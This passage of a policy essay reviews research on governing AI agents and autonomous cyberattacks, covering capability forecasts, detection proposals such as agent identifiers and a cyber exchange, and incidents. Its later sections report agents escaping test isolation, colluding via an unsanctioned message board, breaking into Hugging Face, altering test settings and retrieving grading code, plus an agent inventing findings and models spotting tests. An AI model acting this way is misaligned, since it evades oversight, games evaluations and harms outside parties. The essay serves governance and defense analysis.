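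Agents are still much weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from company data that agents handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's results suggest. He calculates that task lengths extrapolated from those results, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

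So an agent that completes a week-long benchmark task can't necessarily be left alone for a week at a company. But even if benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, capability has grown much faster than the guide's figures implied. This strengthens the capability half of the guide's claim that capability is outrunning governance. The governance half depends on how safeguards have changed.

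### From untested ideas to working safeguards

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz admitted that most of their interventions were largely untested and that many existed only as proposals. This is no longer true of the simpler ones.

Controlled access is one example. The guide includes a story in which vetted security experts get early access to an agent that finds software flaws. Anthropic now runs verification programs that give approved security teams and life scientists fuller access to its models. For other users of Fable 5.2, it automatically sends many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. It also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. However, Anthropic designed these rules itself and could presumably loosen them.

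Limits on what agents may do are also common. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by Australia's industry department. They found that in mid-2026 companies generally gave agents more freedom on internal work, such as coding, where people or software can check the output. Agents that dealt with customers generally had narrow jobs and strict guardrails, and some refused to answer when they couldn't find a relevant source. The consultations were few, so they can't show how common each practice is across the economy.

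The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report incidents, evaluate the models, reduce their risks and secure them adequately. These duties cover parts of the guide's list, but they fall on the model's provider and don't specify how the manufacturer should supervise its purchasing agent.

The harder proposals have made less progress. Reid and colleagues still count agent identity standards and methods for testing groups of agents among the gaps. They also found that companies rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding tools that split up a job. That may not last, since Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Much of companies' control today comes from keeping agents simple or having a person check their work, and no person can check a thousand subagents' work in detail. On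 balance, the guide's warning still looks right.

### Who has used the guide

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, cites the guide in its chapter on agents, though the footnote names only Kraprayoon. It repeats the guide's judgment that the field is "in its infancy" and its concern that investment in agents far exceeds work on governing them. It organizes its own advice around visibility, liability and inclusivity (a say for the people and regions that agents affect) rather than the guide's five outcomes.

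Reid and colleagues list the guide as one of four reputable sources on governing single agents, alongside guidance from Singapore's government, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and the security group OWASP. But both reports use it as background reading, which is weaker evidence of influence than adoption of its scheme by a government or company.

Reid and colleagues also ask who can apply each safeguard when agents interact, a question the guide treats only briefly. The manufacturer can set rules for all its own agents. If its purchasing agent joins a marketplace with other companies' agents, the manufacturer depends on rules that all the companies accept. On the open internet, the agent may meet others whose owners it can't identify, and no central authority can stop them all. The manufacturer can still limit what its own agent does there, but it can't make a stranger's agent keep logs,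 accept a shutdown or reverse a payment.

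## Autonomous cyberattacks: the 2026 reports on detection, reporting and state use

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier. A group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in cyberattacks on about 30 technology companies, financial firms, government agencies and infrastructure operators. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

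IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case, describes the people involved as supervisors who chose targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved its next moves. According to the memo, the agent exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and sometimes overstated or invented its findings. The actual damage is unknown. IAPS therefore recommended keeping up basic security, testing models under realistic conditions and giving defenders early access to the strongest ones.

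The 80–90% figure is also less certain than it seems. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* that Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the AI's share, or whether it counted the human work of building the attack system. If building it took weeks, the AI's share of the whole effort could be much smaller.

### The threshold and the forecast

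In March 2026 Kraprayoon published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* as first author, with Shaun Ee, Brianna Rosen and four others. They use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for an AI system that can run a whole cyber campaign unsupervised, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group.

They take their threshold from a five-level scale by the research organization RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, and the highest is a major power's top-priority operation, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. A HACCA has to reach at least the middle level, which is the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months with up to $1 million. Criminals at this level attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021. In a later Just Security article, *When AI Runs the Operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee set a higher threshold of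 "roughly tens" of hackers and at least $1 million.

The report roughly forecasts that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolates from two sets of tests that measure the longest task an agent can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. The target is a task of one working month, or about 192 hours.

In about mid-2025, models managed tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and that length was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, models would reach 192 hours after about 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, in the second quarter of 2030. In METR's software tests, models managed tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, and the length was doubling every seven months. They would reach 192 hours after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028.

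Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and it needs several assumptions:

- The doubling has to continue at the same pace.
- The tests have to represent a real campaign, although they leave out long-term secrecy, coordination among agents and adapting to an opponent. The slowest of these abilities to develop would set the date.
- A 50% success rate has to be enough. The model behind the software figure could manage only 55-minute tasks at 80% reliability, and starting from there moves late 2028 to about mid-2030.
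- One month has to be long enough. A six-month target would push the range to 2030–2032.

Errors could also run the other way. Attackers can often retry a failed step cheaply, so an unreliable agent may still be dangerous.

The forecast's target is also only one person-month of work, far below the threshold of thirty (ten people working for three months). The smaller target is defensible if many copies of an agent can divide the work as a human team does, but coordination is one of the abilities the tests leave out.

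### How the forecast has held up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, found that fully autonomous attacks were still limited. Later, in April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that AISI stressed this showed success only against small, weakly defended networks.

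By December that qualification was partly out of date. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

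This still falls short of a HACCA. The institute had turned the models' safeguards off, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. To meet the report's threshold, an agent must work unsupervised for months against well-defended networks and keep its own operation supplied and running. A single simulated break-in tests little of that. But the price suggests money won't be the main obstacle.

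Software results also suggest an earlier date. Agents could finish forty-hour tasks by November 2026, so the 192-hour target is only 2.3 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, they would reach it in about March 2028. Progress since December 2025 has been faster, closer to a doubling every four months, and at that pace they would reach it in the second half of 2027. Both dates are very uncertain because METR changed its tasks and benchmarks differ from real work. Still, 2030 now looks late for the technical skills. The tests are much less informative about when an agent could sustain a campaign against active defenders.

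### Rules for states that want these agents

According to the report, states will probably be the first users, and the United States is already interested. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to adopt AI agents for defense and disruption. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* on documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

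*Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), Kraprayoon and Rosen's article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that autonomous cyberattacks could change how states behave. Past campaigns took months of skilled work, and attackers had to weigh the value of staying in a network against the risk of exposure. These demands restrained even aggressive states, and autonomous agents would reduce them. Even when people designed every step, some attacks spread further than intended. NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that many attribute to Russia, caused billions in losses worldwide and hit companies in Russia itself.

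Kraprayoon and Rosen want clear lines of responsibility for autonomous agents, and IAPS adds in its summary of their article that governments should rebuild the institutions they need to respond. Kraprayoon and Rosen go too far when they warn that virtually any system in the world could be attacked. They base this on Mythos Preview having found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, but finding a flaw is only one part of an attack campaign.

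Neither the report nor the Just Security article calls for a total ban, because Kraprayoon and his co-authors expect states to refuse one. Governments regard some uses as legitimate, such as gathering intelligence or disrupting illicit weapons programs. Years of United Nations talks have not produced a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and cyber arms control has also made little progress. The report adds that a ban could be self-defeating if it constrained legitimate users.

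Instead, a president or minister would have to authorize each high-risk offensive operation. Officials would first write a risk assessment, with evidence that the safeguards work and the operation is legal. Legislative committees would oversee the program, much as US committees oversee covert action. This would at least make a named person answerable. But the assessment would only be as reliable as the tests it is based on, and the report warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

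States would also commit to keeping these agents away from nuclear command, control and communications systems. An intrusion there could look like preparation for a first strike, with very little time to clear up the mistake. The commitment is simple and worth having, but it doesn't fully address accidents, the main concern in the report. An operation against an ordinary military target could unintentionally affect equipment that also serves nuclear forces.

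Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues also propose that people monitor any agent sent to destroy physical systems and be able to override it immediately, but they expect operators to have little contact with a HACCA once it is deployed. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid fully autonomous agents from carrying out such attacks. This partial ban may well be right, but it would require some of the restraint they doubt states will show.

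The reporting proposals extend the 2024 plan from dangerous capabilities to incidents. Companies and governments would agree on deadlines, common categories and protected channels for reporting anomalous agent behavior, and a clearinghouse would look for links between cases. Agencies that use these agents would have internal reporting channels and stronger whistleblower protections. States would also agree in advance on how to warn one another and respond together if an agent escaped its operator's control.

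This last part is the least plausible, because a government that lost control of a secret weapon would have to admit that it had built one, possibly to the country it meant to use it against. An outside expert, Bearman (2026), also argues in *AI-Cyber Operations* that the US government and industry must create safeguards if the country is to lead in this field. That argument doesn't settle how much a government will disclose when those safeguards fail.

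### Why detection comes first

*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, published in May 2026, covers attacks by other people's agents. Kraprayoon led the research with Matthew Mittelsteadt. They divide defense into delaying the spread of dangerous tools, hardening targets, detecting attacks and disrupting them. They want governments and companies to prioritize detection, because defenders can't trace or expel an attacker they haven't noticed, and officials can't decide how much to spend on a threat nobody is measuring. Researchers also still know very little about what an agent's attack looks like to defenders.

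Their argument rests partly on modeling of attackers who can keep trying, against whom a modest improvement in detection can matter a lot. If an intrusion takes twenty attempts and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 36% of the time. If that chance rises to 10%, the attacker's success rate falls to about 12%. These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, though a capable agent might.

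The report proposes five mechanisms:

- Agent identifiers: the 2025 field guide's idea, now in the form of signed credentials attached to an agent's traffic.
- Agent honeypots: decoy systems that attract hostile agents so that defenders can study them.
- Automated alert analysis: AI that helps security staff sort warnings. One study found that security centers receive about 4,500 alerts a day and leave 67% unreviewed. In a controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45–61% faster, though a tool that wrongly dismissed a real attack would give false confidence.
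- An alert standard: a common format for AI companies' public warnings, including which model an attacker used and how much of the attack was automated. This could settle the kind of doubt that surrounds the 80–90% figure.
- An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE): an organization that would combine evidence from AI developers, cloud providers and others.

### Agent identifiers

The report illustrates identifiers with an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The agent carries a signed credential that names the hospital, the underlying model, the tasks it may perform and the employee who authorized it. The insurer checks the credential against a registry and gives the agent access. When the agent later requests a patient's old insurance records, which is outside its permitted tasks, the insurer blocks it, warns the rest of the health sector and calls the hospital. The hospital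 finds that someone hijacked the agent with a malicious prompt.

Without the credential, the insurer might have seen only unusual software traffic and had no one to call. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure, especially health care and finance. These sectors are adopting agents early, regulators already supervise them, and attacks on them do serious harm. One study associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in deaths among their patients. Large hospitals and banks could also push agent providers to issue identifiers, since providers have little reason to issue them while nobody checks them. Several incompatible standards are already competing, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agreement soon.

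Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents running on models that attackers host themselves will usually carry no identifier. Credentials can also be stolen or forged, and a valid one doesn't prove that an agent is behaving well. The benefit is mostly indirect. Once many legitimate agents have identifiers, defenders can look more closely at the rest and notice when a known agent starts acting strangely. That seems useful, but it depends on wide adoption. This approach could also burden small developers and private users whose harmless agents have no credential.

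Linking agents to people also reduces privacy. In the hospital example, the insurer's logs would connect a named employee to everything the agent did. Across many organizations, such records could reveal who works with whom and how their businesses run. Keeping them for investigations may conflict with the EU's data protection law, which requires organizations to hold no more personal data than they need. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing who gave it, but they add complexity and few organizations use them yet. A registry should probably start with the minimum information described as useful in the report (an identifier, its basic origin and whether it is still valid) and collect more only if that proves inadequate.

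### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

An attack may involve several AI models, cloud services and victims, so each company might see only an innocent-looking part of it. The ACE would put these parts together, warn those at risk and eventually coordinate action against the attackers. Industry would run it, ideally with government sponsorship to keep it working for the public. The ACE would be global and deal only with hostile agents, whereas existing groups mostly serve one industry or country.

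The ACE is modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share evidence of scams. The exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it shares is new to the recipient. This is good evidence that rival companies can cooperate. But the ACE might need chat logs and records of models' reasoning, and a customer's conversation with an AI model is much harder to share than a suspicious web address.

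Mittelsteadt and colleagues also point to a program, covering about 70% of the North American electricity market, in which American utilities automatically send network data to a central body. A similar system for AI companies could monitor traffic from vast numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. The report recommends strong security, techniques for analyzing data without pooling it, and research into how little data the system could work with. That research should come before anyone installs sensors, because a breach would expose users' private data and show attackers what defenders can see.

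Companies may still withhold information because they fear privacy lawsuits, antitrust cases or losing trade secrets. The ACE would also see little of an attacker who runs an open model on private computers. It would work best against attackers who rely on big providers, as the group in the Anthropic case did.

The report identifies the United States as the most natural sponsor because it hosts many of the main companies. This may not appeal to Europeans. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU needs its own strategy for real-time monitoring and less dependence on American frontier models. The report also allows for a network of regional exchanges, which would be easier to agree on but might miss links between cases.

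### The break-in at Hugging Face

Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues' March report includes a story set in 2029. US intelligence agencies are testing a prototype HACCA in a closed environment when it escapes into a classified network. Many hours pass before an engineer notices some odd logs. The agencies think they have removed it, but months later a mysterious attacker appears around the world. The agencies recognize it as their own system but can't tell the public.

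Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

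The story was right that a test could cause the incident and that agents could get past the barriers around the test, but it set the incident three years too late. It also described a single secret weapon, while the real case involved hundreds of agents at a commercial company. An outside investigator published its findings the following month, whereas an intelligence agency would probably have disclosed much less.

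Few of the proposed reporting channels existed in July. An executive order had set out the voluntary federal clearinghouse only about a month earlier. California's and the EU's incident-reporting rules were in force, though it isn't clear that either covered a break-in during an internal test. The ACE and the alert standard, both proposed in May, were still only proposals.

A working ACE might have helped Hugging Face trace the attack to OpenAI sooner and warn other platforms. Identifiers would probably have helped less, because OpenAI had no reason to give outside credentials to agents it thought were isolated. Hugging Face would have seen unidentified traffic, which is suspicious but doesn't show whom to contact. The alert standard could have led to a faster and more consistent public account.

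None of these channels would have stopped the agents from getting out. The March report's less prominent advice on testing matters more for preventing escapes. It recommends building test environments that can contain a system designed to find flaws, and monitoring constantly for attempts to leave. The message board was probably the best chance to catch the problem early, but only someone monitoring it inside OpenAI could have acted on it.

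Companies may also become less willing to report incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The March report recommends legal protection for companies that report incidents. The lawsuit shows how difficult this protection will be to design, because a report that helps protect other organizations could also be evidence that the company was careless.
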